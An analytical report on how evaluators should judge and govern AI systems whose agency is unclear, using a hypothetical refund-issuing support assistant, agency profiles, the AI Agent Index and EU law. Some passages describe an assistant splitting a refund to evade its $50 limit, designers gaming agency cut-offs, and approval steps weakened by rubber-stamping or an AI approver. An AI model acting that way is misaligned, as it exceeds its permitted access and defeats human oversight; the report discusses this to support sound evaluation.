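# Decision rules for evaluating AI systems whose agency status is indeterminate

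## What makes it unclear whether an AI system is an agent

Software companies use the term "AI agent" for a program that works through a task in several steps, chooses its own means and acts on the results. A spell-checker is a tool because it does only what its user or designer directs. Many AI systems fit neither description well. People still have to decide how to test these systems, what to give them access to and who is responsible for what they do, usually before philosophers agree on what an agent is.

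Philosophers and AI researchers are not close to agreeing on what an agent is. Facal (2026), reporting on a symposium of the two professions in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, noted that in philosophy an agent is typically a member of a moral and political community, while AI researchers often use the word without presupposing an inner life or moral responsibility. The thinner sense is enough for practical purposes, so this report follows *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) in defining agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. An agent is a system that has this capacity to a sufficient degree. The definition does not imply consciousness or blame. In this report, "evaluator" means anyone who has to apply it, including a developer's test team, a government institute, an auditor, or a firm about to put the system to work.

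### The support assistant

The support assistant is a hypothetical system that an online retailer runs to handle customers' complaints. It consists of a large language model, which produces text by predicting likely next words, and a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Its instructions are to resolve complaints within company policy, but they don't specify how. It can look up an order, query the carrier's tracking page, write to the customer or issue a refund, and it chooses which of these to do and in what order. It keeps notes between sessions, so a complaint from Monday can affect a reply on Thursday. It can refund up to $50 without human approval, and larger refunds go to a member of staff.

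In some ways the assistant looks like an agent. It selects means to an end, carries unfinished tasks from one day to the next, moves money, and tries something else when the tracking page is down. But the retailer wrote its goal and can change it at any time, and the assistant does nothing until a customer writes. Without the harness, it is only a model that continues text and, after training, retains no trace of what it has processed. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares such a bare model to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who writes himself notes and takes photographs to regain the agency he lost. The assistant's notes file serves a similar purpose. Reasonable people disagree about whether such a file restores agency or only compensates for the lack of it.

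An evaluator of this system has to choose what to test. A tool needs checks that it gets orders and policy right. A possible agent also needs checks of what it tends to do when free to choose, for instance when the quickest way to end a complaint is a refund that policy forbids. The evaluator must also decide whether to keep the $50 permission and whether to add agent safeguards, which are measures suited to a system that may act on its own, such as action logs, monitoring and human approval. Someone must also be responsible for the losses if the assistant repeatedly refunds a fraudster, whether that is the retailer, the model's developer or whoever wrote the harness.

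The most remote decision is whether the system's own interests count. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, distinguished three levels of agency at the symposium Facal reported on. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency also requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to revise them in the light of reasons. Sebo tied moral status and responsibility more closely to the intentional and rational levels. The assistant plausibly reaches the minimal level, but whether it reaches a higher one is contested. It would therefore be consistent for an evaluator to restrict the assistant's refunds as they would an agent's while giving no thought to its welfare.

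The evaluator can under-attribute agency by treating an agent as a tool, or over-attribute it by treating a tool as an agent. Both errors are harder to avoid because the doubt about the assistant has at least three causes.

### Missing evidence and a vague word

Some of the doubt comes from not knowing what happens inside the system. Suppose the assistant refunds angry customers more often than polite ones. It may be steering towards closed complaints, since refunds close them. Or angry messages may resemble the messages that came before refunds in its training text. The transcripts could look the same either way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes how existing accounts define agency by a capacity for certain kinds of behaviour and so use behaviour as its marker, even though behaviour can easily mislead about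 what happens inside.

Examining a model's internal states helps somewhat in judging whether it is an agent. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024), the philosopher Christian List cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that individual neurons in language models reliably encode places and dates, which he counts as support for the view that such models represent the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if a model's words refer to things by way of its internal states, it does not follow that the model refers to them intentionally. This overview also finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them. It seems right that the step from representation to agency needs more support, because encoding the location of Paris is not the same as having a goal. These disputes are still about facts that researchers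 could investigate.

Other doubts would remain after every experiment. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines improving a simple thermostat bit by bit, giving it an eye that can spot shivering occupants, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and then the ability to buy boiler fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. He says there is no "magic moment" when it turns into a system that really represents the world. Dennett is discussing belief, but the change from tool to agent can be just as gradual. A version of the assistant might at first only draft replies for staff, then look up orders, select its own tools, keep notes, issue refunds of $5 and later $50, and finally run the whole complaints department for a year. The drafting program is a tool, and most people would call the year-long manager an agent, but nobody can name the step at which one became the other. More data would not help,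 because "agent", like "tall", has no exact cutoff.

AI systems that fall between clear non-agents and clear agents have indeterminate agency. Even when all the relevant facts are known, the concept of an agent neither clearly includes them nor clearly excludes them. Speakers could draw the line at any of several equally justified places, called admissible cut-offs.

### What the observer brings along

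Two evaluators can also disagree because they are unknowingly asking different questions. Abel and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that this is always possible with agency, because any measurement of it is relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments the observer makes beforehand. They use a four-part definition taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two co-authors. Under this definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Using a thermostat as their running example, they argue that applying each of the four conditions requires a decision from the observer.

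It can be unclear where a system's boundary lies. An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary around the switch alone or include the sensor and the boiler. The paper repeats Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which belongs with the person for some activities and with the world for others. In a learning program, the boundary might include the whole neural network and its random-number generator or only the last few layers, and this choice can change technical quantities such as the best available policy (the rule that maps situations to actions). The assistant has at least three plausible boundaries: the model alone, which cannot issue refunds; the model with its harness and notes; or all of these with the staff who approve large refunds.

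Agency also depends on where an action originates. A bird that flaps its wings has acted, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has not. In harder cases, the answer depends on which variables the observer puts into the causal model. Abel and colleagues draw on earlier work by Kenton and co-authors to claim that one reasonable set of variables can reveal an agent where another reasonable set reveals none. If the model of a thermostat contains only room temperature, switch and boiler, the heating seems to originate in the switch. If the model also includes the householder's hand setting the dial, the heating seems to originate with the householder. Similarly, if the model of the assistant's refunds contains only the message, tool call and refund, the tool call originates in the assistant. If the model also includes the retailer's instructions and the developer's training choices,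 the assistant starts to look like a relay.

The goal condition is the most difficult to apply, because anything with outputs can be described as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of setting the room to 20°, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem appears in mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour. If the reward R(s, a) is 0 for every action a in every state s, then every policy earns a total of zero and is therefore optimal, so zero reward fits any behaviour. To get a more informative answer, the observer must add a principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help explain the behaviour.

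The assistant's $30 refund for a lost parcel fits "resolve the complaint", "close the ticket fast" and "follow the retailer's instructions" equally well. An evaluator can do more to distinguish these goals than the philosophical argument suggests. Watching behaviour is not enough to determine the reward, but an evaluator can also intervene, for example by setting up a case in which the fast way to close a ticket leaves the customer worse off. Such tests will separate some candidate goals, and measures of goal-directedness build on this idea. They will not rule out the zero reward or separate goals that lead to different behaviour only in cases nobody thought to try.

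Adaptivity, the last criterion, depends on which changes the observer counts. The thermostat adapts if a change in output is enough, because its output changes with the temperature, but not if its rule has to change. Both descriptions are correct. For the assistant, the answer also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If the notes file is inside the boundary, the system can change between Monday and Thursday and give a different reply to the same message. If the file is outside, it is one more input to a model whose parameters stay the same, so the system has not adapted.

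Since the definition requires all the conditions together, changing one commitment is enough to flip the verdict. This is a strong result if it holds, but Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they offer neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary and then ask which principles for choosing one are defensible, which leaves open whether the choice is arbitrary. An evaluator usually has a reason to prefer one frame. For example, the permission to refund belongs to the model and harness together, so an evaluator asking about that permission needs a boundary around both, while one asking about swapping in a different model needs a narrower boundary. Once the commitments are in place, whether the system meets them is an ordinary question of fact.

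Having two frames differs from vagueness. A vague word can leave one question without an answer, whereas two frames produce two questions, each of which may have a clear answer.

### Whether language models are agents

Barandiaran, who helped to write the 2009 definition, reads it much more strictly than Abel and colleagues do. On his reading, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself, and its norms must arise from what it needs to keep existing. The standard example is a bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and also makes sugar good for it and poison bad. Barandiaran and Almendros apply this test to language models. They argue that a model does not maintain itself, since people and machines do that for it. Nor does it have norms of its own, since the error function that shaped it came from outside and nothing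 is at stake for it when it fails. They are more lenient on the remaining condition, that an agent be the source of its interaction with the world. A bare model only reacts to prompts, but memory, planning and tools partly overcome this limit because they let the model's outputs change what it reacts to next.

The support assistant has memory and tools, so it partly meets that condition, but it fails the other two. I think this should neither worry nor comfort an evaluator much if the concern is refunds, because Barandiaran and Almendros deny *autonomous* agency specifically. A system can pursue a goal that somebody else gave it, so an assistant with no norms of its own can still empty the refund account. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models easily count as agents under older, computational theories of mind, and they warn that dismissive accounts overlook these systems' real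 capacities, including the risk to society.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, denies agency on other grounds. He holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. AI systems, he argues, get their purposes from outside and behave deterministically, except where developers have deliberately added randomness. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) similarly argues that random variation in a model's output is neither choice nor authorship. Rehak's definition demands much more than steering towards a goal, and anyone who makes consciousness a requirement will conclude that AI systems are not agents. His claim that they have no internal representation at all is also hard to reconcile with the neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark found. He makes a better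 political point, that calling such systems independent agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and deploy them for their own purposes. This applies to the retailer whether or not its assistant is an agent.

Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Taking this stance means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The alternatives are the physical stance, in which we predict behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, in which we assume that a thing will do what its designer meant it to do, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at the set time.

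Dennett's criterion for belief looks far too generous, an objection he raises himself. The lectern in his lecture room might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, which would explain why it stays put. Dennett rules the lectern out because this story predicts nothing that the audience did not already know. Robert Nozick objected that Martians clever enough to compute the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance for humans either, and asked whether humans would then be believers only in the eyes of the less clever. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern, because indefinitely many combinations of finger movements and sounds amount to ordering the same 500 shares, and all of them have the same effect on the market. Observers are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

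Whether the assistant counts as an agent depends mainly on whether attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour better than the design stance does. If the rule "refund when a parcel is ten days late" predicts its refunds equally well, attributing goals adds nothing. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a condition of unity that sharpens the test. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours, but the animal's desire for food unites them. Suppose the assistant similarly traces a lost parcel by checking the tracking page one day, writing to the carrier the next and questioning the customer on the third. If these actions have nothing in common except the complaint they serve to resolve, a goal explains something that no simple rule does.

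List adopts this approach but allows that good explanation may be evidence of agency without being what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. An evaluator can therefore be wrong about whether a system is an agent. The standard objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" whose outputs fit its inputs statistically, and that its answers change with the wording of the question, which is evidence against stable beliefs. List replies, following Levinstein and Herrmann, that training to predict text may produce belief-like states as a by-product, because an accurate map of the world helps prediction, and that whether it has done so is largely an empirical matter. Describing a system in terms of algorithms does not make a description in terms of goals false, just as describing a person's neurons does not rule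 out describing that person as a voter. This answers the parrot objection in principle, but inconsistency in a particular system is still evidence against its agency, and an evaluator has to measure it.

According to Neuroscience News, the philosopher Frank Martela applied these criteria to two agents that run on language models, one of which plays Minecraft, and found functional free will in both. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects to List on the grounds of consciousness and evaded responsibility, and cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they presumed them conscious. Those studies are evidence about what people mean by free will, but they do little to settle the narrower question of whether a system steers towards a goal.

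Several speakers at the 2026 symposium thought the yes-or-no question was badly put and treated agency as a matter of degree. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) rate systems on seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each with its own scale. This gives a system an agency profile instead of a label. A motion-sensitive light switch scores almost nothing. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and a sponge larva that swims towards light have low profiles, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either "some title to being an agent". A profile describes the assistant better than "agent" or "non-agent" does, and it makes the many steps from drafting program to department manager much easier to understand.

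### Why a matter of degree still needs a decision

Treating agency as a matter of degree does not, however, settle whether to let an AI system issue refunds, because that permission is either on or off. The evaluator can reduce the stakes by lowering the refund limit from $40 to $20, and often should, but any given refund still either goes out at once or waits for a member of staff. Similarly, a team with one week for testing either runs the trials that look for unwanted goals or spends the week on something else. The law often sets sharp thresholds for things that change gradually, such as a minimum voting age of 18, even though people do not mature overnight.

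The suitable decision rule depends on the source of the doubt. If evidence is missing, a probability makes sense. An evaluator may think it 30% likely that the assistant steers towards closing tickets at the customer's expense, run a test that could change that estimate, and withhold the refund tool until the result is in. If the assistant is a borderline case, waiting for more evidence doesn't help. People can read every log and note and still disagree about the word "agent", and it is far from obvious what a 30% probability would then be a probability of. Some theories of choice treat borderline cases like ignorance, and others do not. If people disagree because they use different frames, the problem is easier to fix. The evaluator can write down which boundary and which standard of goal-pursuit the decision needs, then ask again whether the assistant is an agent.

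In practice the sources of doubt occur together, and an evaluator may not know which one applies. A rough check is to ask the people who disagree what finding would change their minds. If one of them can name a test, there is still evidence to collect. If nobody can, the case may be indeterminate, or they may just not have thought of a test. Dennett insists that when and why there is no fact of the matter is itself an objective matter, so an evaluator can be wrong to say that no fact would settle the question, and that mistake would benefit a retailer that wants to skip the tests.

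## Describing the system before giving it a label

People who disagree about whether the support assistant is an agent can still agree on many facts about it, such as which refunds need approval. An agency profile records these facts and leaves the yes-or-no label for later. The profile's usefulness depends on which properties it includes, and researchers have proposed quite different lists.

### Which properties to rate

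Several of the later lists draw on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which treats agency as a matter of degree. It names four characteristics that tend to increase agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built to achieve one particular measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time, or to which it predicts far ahead.

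Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes everything down. A more agentic system takes only the topic and does the searching and selecting, so the user no longer says which papers matter. Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They also insisted that using the word does not shift responsibility away from people.

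*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The autonomy scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. Efficacy combines how much a system can change in its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from one goal that the system pursues directly to goals it generates for itself, and generality ranges from a single task to all human cognitive work.

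*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which means acting for reasons. A system's profile is its set of values on all five, so it may not make sense to ask which of two systems has "more" agency. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with the eyes, scores high on everything except efficacy. Dung still counts that person as an agent, so a very low value on one dimension does not by itself rule out agency.

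In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade only autonomy, based on the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the system for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and preferences but can't take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, who steps in only when the system is stuck or needs approval. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read a log and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, since the same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five.

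"Autonomy" means different things on different lists. For Dung, a system has minimal autonomy if it can start acting without a prompt. ChatGPT can't, so it lacks minimal autonomy, as does the support assistant, which waits for customers. The same assistant rates in the middle of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it handles most of a complaint without direction. Chan and colleagues mostly treat autonomy as part of directness of impact, and they deny agency to highly autonomous factory robots whose actions affect only the product in front of them. A rating of "autonomy: medium" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the scale.

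Chai and Railton list seven capacities, and *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight dimensions, including degrees of freedom and influence. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, also list eight, each starting at a "non-agentic" level so that the typology covers plain tools too. They tested it on 43 real systems with the help of OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, and its structure barely changed. The test was weak because the same tool collected the cases, classified them and suggested the revisions. It seems unlikely that one list will become standard, and an evaluator doesn't need a standard list. For the assistant, the list has to cover whatever affects refunds.

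### What the evaluator can read off, and what takes judgement

Directness of impact is the easiest property to establish, because the retailer's engineers can list the assistant's tools, its refund limit and the points at which staff must approve an action. Underspecification is nearly as easy to establish, because anyone can read the instructions.

The user's role depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here means the customer. The customer supplies information and preferences, roughly as a consultant does. But the retailer cares about the role of its staff, who have no part in a $30 refund but must approve an $80 one. A single level for the whole system would hide this difference, so it makes more sense to record a level for each kind of action.

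Efficacy is hard to rate when an assistant issues refunds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and mediated ones, in which a human has to turn the system's output into a real effect. A refund fits none of these, because the assistant moves real money without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object. A system of limited powers gets E.2 if the evaluator calls the environment mediated, but E.3 if the evaluator treats a bank account like a physical environment because the loss is real and may be hard to reverse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the scale as a heuristic that needs refinement, and its treatment of payments is one thing to refine.

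Saying that the assistant planned takes still more interpretation, because a log doesn't show whether it was aiming for the refund from the start or took each step because similar steps usually follow one another. A log also doesn't show which of two kinds of control a system uses, a related distinction that Dung draws within goal-directedness. A system using goal-directed control represents how valuable various outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and works out the best action from the two. A system using habitual control has learned only which actions tend to go well in which situations.

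Intentionality is the furthest from anything an evaluator can observe. On Dung's account, a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. A customer-service transcript will not establish that a system meets this condition, so the accurate entry is "not established" rather than "absent".

Some researchers would like to replace these judgements with measurements. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, object that a single ladder of levels is too simple. A robot may manage alone on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space, or navigate alone while people set its goals. As a metric they use empowerment, which is the channel capacity between a system's actions and the observations it can expect afterwards:

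C = max I(A; O)

Here I(A; O) is the number of bits that the choice of action A provides about the next observation O, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. C is zero if the system's actions don't affect what it observes next. In a toy maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, the measure distinguished versions of an artificial agent with zero, intermediate and high agency.

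For the refund decision, though, empowerment is the wrong measure, because it depends on how many distinguishable outcomes the assistant can produce and not on how much money the retailer could lose. If each of the assistant's four tools leads to its own distinguishable result, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, whether the refund tool pays out a fixed $5 or a fixed $5,000.

Feng and colleagues sketch a test for autonomy that they call an assisted evaluation. The system first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a threshold T, it counts as level 5. If not, a standby user gives more help each round, starting with approvals and then advice, until the system reaches T. The help it needed determines its level. This works well for a system that asks for help when it should, but it can underrate the autonomy of a careless one. An assistant that never consults anyone and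 gets 70% of complaints right when T is 90% would be rated below level 5, even though in service it would go on paying refunds by itself. The evaluator should therefore record how often the system asks for help separately from how often it needs it.

### A profile of the support assistant

The profile below combines properties from several lists. The letter codes are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, and the roles are those of Feng and colleagues.

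| Property | What the evaluator records | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Instructions name the result and leave the steps open | High |
| Autonomy | Handles most complaints alone; staff decide refunds above $50 | A.3 |
| Role of staff | No part in small refunds; must approve large ones | Observer up to $50, approver above |
| Efficacy | Pays up to $50 per refund and writes to customers | E.2 or E.3 |
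| Goal complexity | Splits a complaint into tracing the parcel, choosing a remedy and telling the customer | GC.3 |
| Generality | Handles several kinds of complaint and nothing else | G.2 |
| Starting unprompted | Waits for a customer's message | No |
| Goal-directedness | Its refunds fit more than one goal | Open |
| Intentionality | No evidence that it reflects on reasons | Not established |

Someone could dispute the A.3 rating, because the next level up describes a system that performs all its tasks independently in certain circumstances, and "refunds up to $50" might be such a circumstance. But this dispute is much smaller than one over whether the assistant is an agent, and both sides can argue it using the facts in the middle column.

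### How the AI Agent Index turns a profile into a label

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, documents prominent AI agents as of 31 December 2025. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) had to make a yes-or-no decision about many systems, and they included only those that met all four agency criteria.

To meet the first criterion, autonomy, a system must perform most tasks independently, though it may rely on people for critical decisions. This is A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Staufer and colleagues equate it with level 2 on the scale of user roles, but the match is loose. A user who does half the planning and half the work fits level 2, yet the system working with that user does not perform most tasks independently.

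The goal complexity criterion requires a system to pursue high-level objectives by breaking them into subgoals. In practice, the system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. Environmental interaction requires the system to make substantial changes to the world beyond conversation. In practice, it must have write access to a computer and be able to choose tools. The last criterion, generality, has no numerical test, but it requires the system to cope with underspecified instructions and adapt to new tasks instead of performing a single narrow function.

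Searches with AI research tools produced 95 candidates, and the Index includes 30 of them. Some of the other 65 were agents but failed to meet other criteria. A system also had to have attracted public interest or come from a significant developer, and it had to be publicly available, usable without programming and general-purpose. The Index excludes GitHub Copilot because it is a coding-only agent, but includes Claude Code because it can do general tasks using code.

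Staufer and colleagues annotated ambiguous cases in depth and decided whether to include them only after the full evaluation. Their scheme has 45 fields per system, including tools, memory, approval requirements and ways to stop the system. This is a sensible order for an evaluator to copy, because the description is useful whatever the decision. The description also seems easier to agree on than the decision. Annotators had to resolve discrepancies in 37 of the final Index's 1,350 fields, fewer than 3%. This figure slightly understates disagreement, because a second annotator reviewed each entry instead of writing an independent one. In their account of the method, Staufer and colleagues do not report how many cases were ambiguous or what decided them.

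The support assistant meets all four agency criteria. It resolves most complaints without staff. For a lost parcel, it makes four calls to look up the order, check the tracking page, pay $30 and write to the customer. It chooses its own tools, and the refund tool gives it write access to something that matters. It also handles damaged goods and billing errors, so it is not confined to one narrow function. The Index would still leave it out because the general-purpose requirement excludes systems that work in one domain, so absence from the Index is not evidence that a system is a tool.

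### Changing one feature at a time

The next table shows what happens to the assistant's label under the four agency criteria when the retailer changes only one feature.

| Change | Label | Refunds without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Staff must click "continue" after every two tool calls | Flips to non-agent: too few calls in a row | Up to $50 |
| The retailer fixes the order in which the tools run | Flips: no choice of tools | Up to $50 |
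| The retailer restricts it to lost parcels | Flips: single narrow function | Up to $50 |
| The retailer removes the refund tool | Depends on the reading | None |
| Staff approve every refund | Stays an agent | None |
| The retailer deletes the notes file | Stays an agent | Up to $50 |
| The refund limit rises to $5,000 | Stays an agent | Up to $5,000 |

Whether the assistant is labelled an agent is almost unrelated to how much money it can pay out. Three changes make it a non-agent but leave it able to pay out $50. After the first, it needs only two calls to do harm, one to find the order and one to refund it. Raising the limit a hundredfold doesn't change the label, because no criterion mentions an amount. Requiring approval for every refund doesn't change it either, because the assistant would still do most of the work and rely on people for critical decisions. The Index includes ChatGPT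 Agent even though it asks for approval at checkout.

Without the refund tool, the assistant could still write to its notes file and choose among its remaining tools, so it would pass a literal reading of the test for environmental interaction. But the criterion behind the test is about making substantial changes to the world, and the assistant would hardly be doing that.

None of this makes the criteria bad for choosing products worth documenting, which was their purpose. An evaluator who used them to decide whether a system may issue refunds would be applying them to a different purpose.

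### Staying just below the line

Once a label brings duties, designers have a reason to keep their systems just below the cut-off. The retailer could add the "continue" button after every two calls and describe its assistant as a tool. It could also split the assistant into two programs, one that investigates and recommends and another that pays whatever the first recommends. Each program would fail at least one criterion, but together they would do what the assistant does now. This is a prediction based on incentives, not on what companies have done. A listing in the Index brings publicity and some scrutiny but no legal duty, so companies currently have little to gain by avoiding it.

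The proposal for autonomy certificates shows how the incentive could arise. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which a system may operate, based on a case the developer submits. They acknowledge that two levels may differ little in risk. A level 5 system that can earn money alone may look more dangerous than a level 4 system that cannot, but the risks are similar if the level 4 system needs only one simple approval from the user to succeed. They also worry about users who approve everything without reading it. Their definition allows a "user" to be another AI system, so a second model that approved every refund could bring the assistant down from level 5 to level 4 with no person involved.

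Evaluators have some defences against gaming. Staufer and colleagues assessed agent-building platforms by the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. Under that approach, a retailer would gain little from a cap that it can lift in a settings menu. An evaluator can also check what an approval step does in practice. If staff have approved 2,000 large refunds and refused none, either the assistant makes very good decisions or staff aren't reading the requests. A cut-off is also harder to game when it applies directly to the harmful action. A designer can rearrange tool calls without changing what the system does, but a system with a $50 limit on unapproved refunds can't easily pay out $500 without approval, provided the evaluator adds together the payments when a refund has been split.

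### One number for the whole profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not average their ratings, but a manager with a long list of systems may want to. Three of their four worked examples show how averaging can hide differences between systems. They rate AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, which averages 1.75. On the same dimensions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, an average of 3.25, and a Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.5. The car and the chatbot have similar averages, although only the car can hit a person.

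The same happens with the assistant. With efficacy at E.3, it scores 3, 3, 3 and 2, an average of 2.75. If a $5,000 limit raised its efficacy by one step, the average would rise to 3. Letting it write poems and translate letters might instead raise its generality by one step, which would also give an average of 3. The levels are only ranks, and nobody has shown that the step from A.1 to A.2 is as large as the step from A.4 to A.5, so averaging them has little meaning.

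Requiring a system to meet every criterion, as the Index does, avoids averaging but can also overlook risky systems. A program that only executes trades worth millions could fail on generality and so not receive the label, no matter how much money it could lose. If one high rating were enough, the label would cover the trading program, but also many factory robots. For a decision about permissions, it is safer to keep the ratings separate and ask which ones matter to that decision. For refunds, efficacy and the role of staff matter, and generality hardly does.

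### The model is not the system

If a retailer buys a model from a large developer and uses it to build a complaints assistant, the developer's description of the model would not accurately describe the assistant. The model alone cannot issue refunds, so it has lower efficacy than the assistant. It has higher generality because it can also write code and discuss medieval history, while the harness confines the assistant to complaints. Test scores also depend on the harness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that one model's profile may vary hugely with its environment and tools, and they recommend reassessing each deployment regularly.

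Safety documents mostly cover the model rather than the agent built on it. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations specific to the agent for only four of the 30 systems in the Index: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of their case studies puts the number at two.) Even four may be too many, because the Index's entry on Claude Code's safety evaluations cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card, or safety report, of the model Claude Opus 4.5. For 25 of the 30 systems, the developers had disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and ran no tests of their own, so some developers may have done evaluations that they didn't publish, but a retailer choosing a product can't rely on those.

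Often no single company can write the whole profile. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the Index's case studies, lets businesses build their own agents from templates. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The retailer using the support assistant knows its own refund policy and approval steps, but has to ask the developer about the rest.

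A profile therefore needs a date, the model version, the list of tools and the permissions in force. Under the certificate scheme, a change to the tools or operating environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then apply again, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The same rule would suit the assistant. If the retailer gives it a tool for changing delivery addresses, the $50 limit no longer caps the loss it can cause a customer, because it can now send a $900 laptop to the wrong house without issuing a refund.

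## Testing what the system can do, whatever it is called

Giving the support assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses would let it do more harm to customers, whether or not anyone called it an agent. Many regulators and AI companies therefore start with a system's capability, meaning what it can do under given conditions, and decide whether to call it an agent later, if at all.

### The case for ignoring the label

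The argument rests on four claims:

1. The harm a system can do depends on its abilities and its access.
2. Calling it an agent or a tool changes neither.
3. Tests can reveal its abilities.
4. An evaluator should test for whatever the harm depends on, if the tests are affordable.

If all four are true, a system's label should not decide whether it is tested. A liar can get $50 out of the retailer whether the assistant weighed the lie or merely matched it to similar messages in its training text. A test with invented lies would expose the weakness in both cases.

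Harm depends not only on a system's abilities and access but also on its propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose. An assistant that could split a $200 refund into four payments of $50 does no damage if it never does so. Propensity matters less when a fraudster asks for the split, since the assistant then only has to comply. An assistant that misreads the refund policy may also lose more money than a more capable one with the same tools, so the tests have to cover reliability as well as skill.

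A label can affect how people treat the software without changing the software itself. Staff who think of the assistant as a tool may approve its large refunds without reading the requests. This is a reason to choose labels carefully, but the tests are still necessary whatever the label.

The claim that tests can reveal abilities is the weakest. If the assistant makes a forbidden refund in a test, it can make one. If it doesn't, it may still be able to, because the evaluator may have asked badly or given up too soon.

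### AI agents in European law

The European Union's AI Act already takes roughly this approach. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of artefact. The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient. They cover AI systems and general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to systems meant to interact with people, which would include the support assistant if the retailer sells in the EU. Further requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028.

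The EU does not use a yes-or-no label for agency, but it treats several features from an agency profile as risk factors. For example, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models that brings extra duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the missing definition of an AI agent as deliberate, because a definition tied to one kind of software would need constant updating. They argue that the rules for a particular agent depend on its domain, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. The provider's basic task is to list the system's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, which is much more important than classifying its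 architecture.

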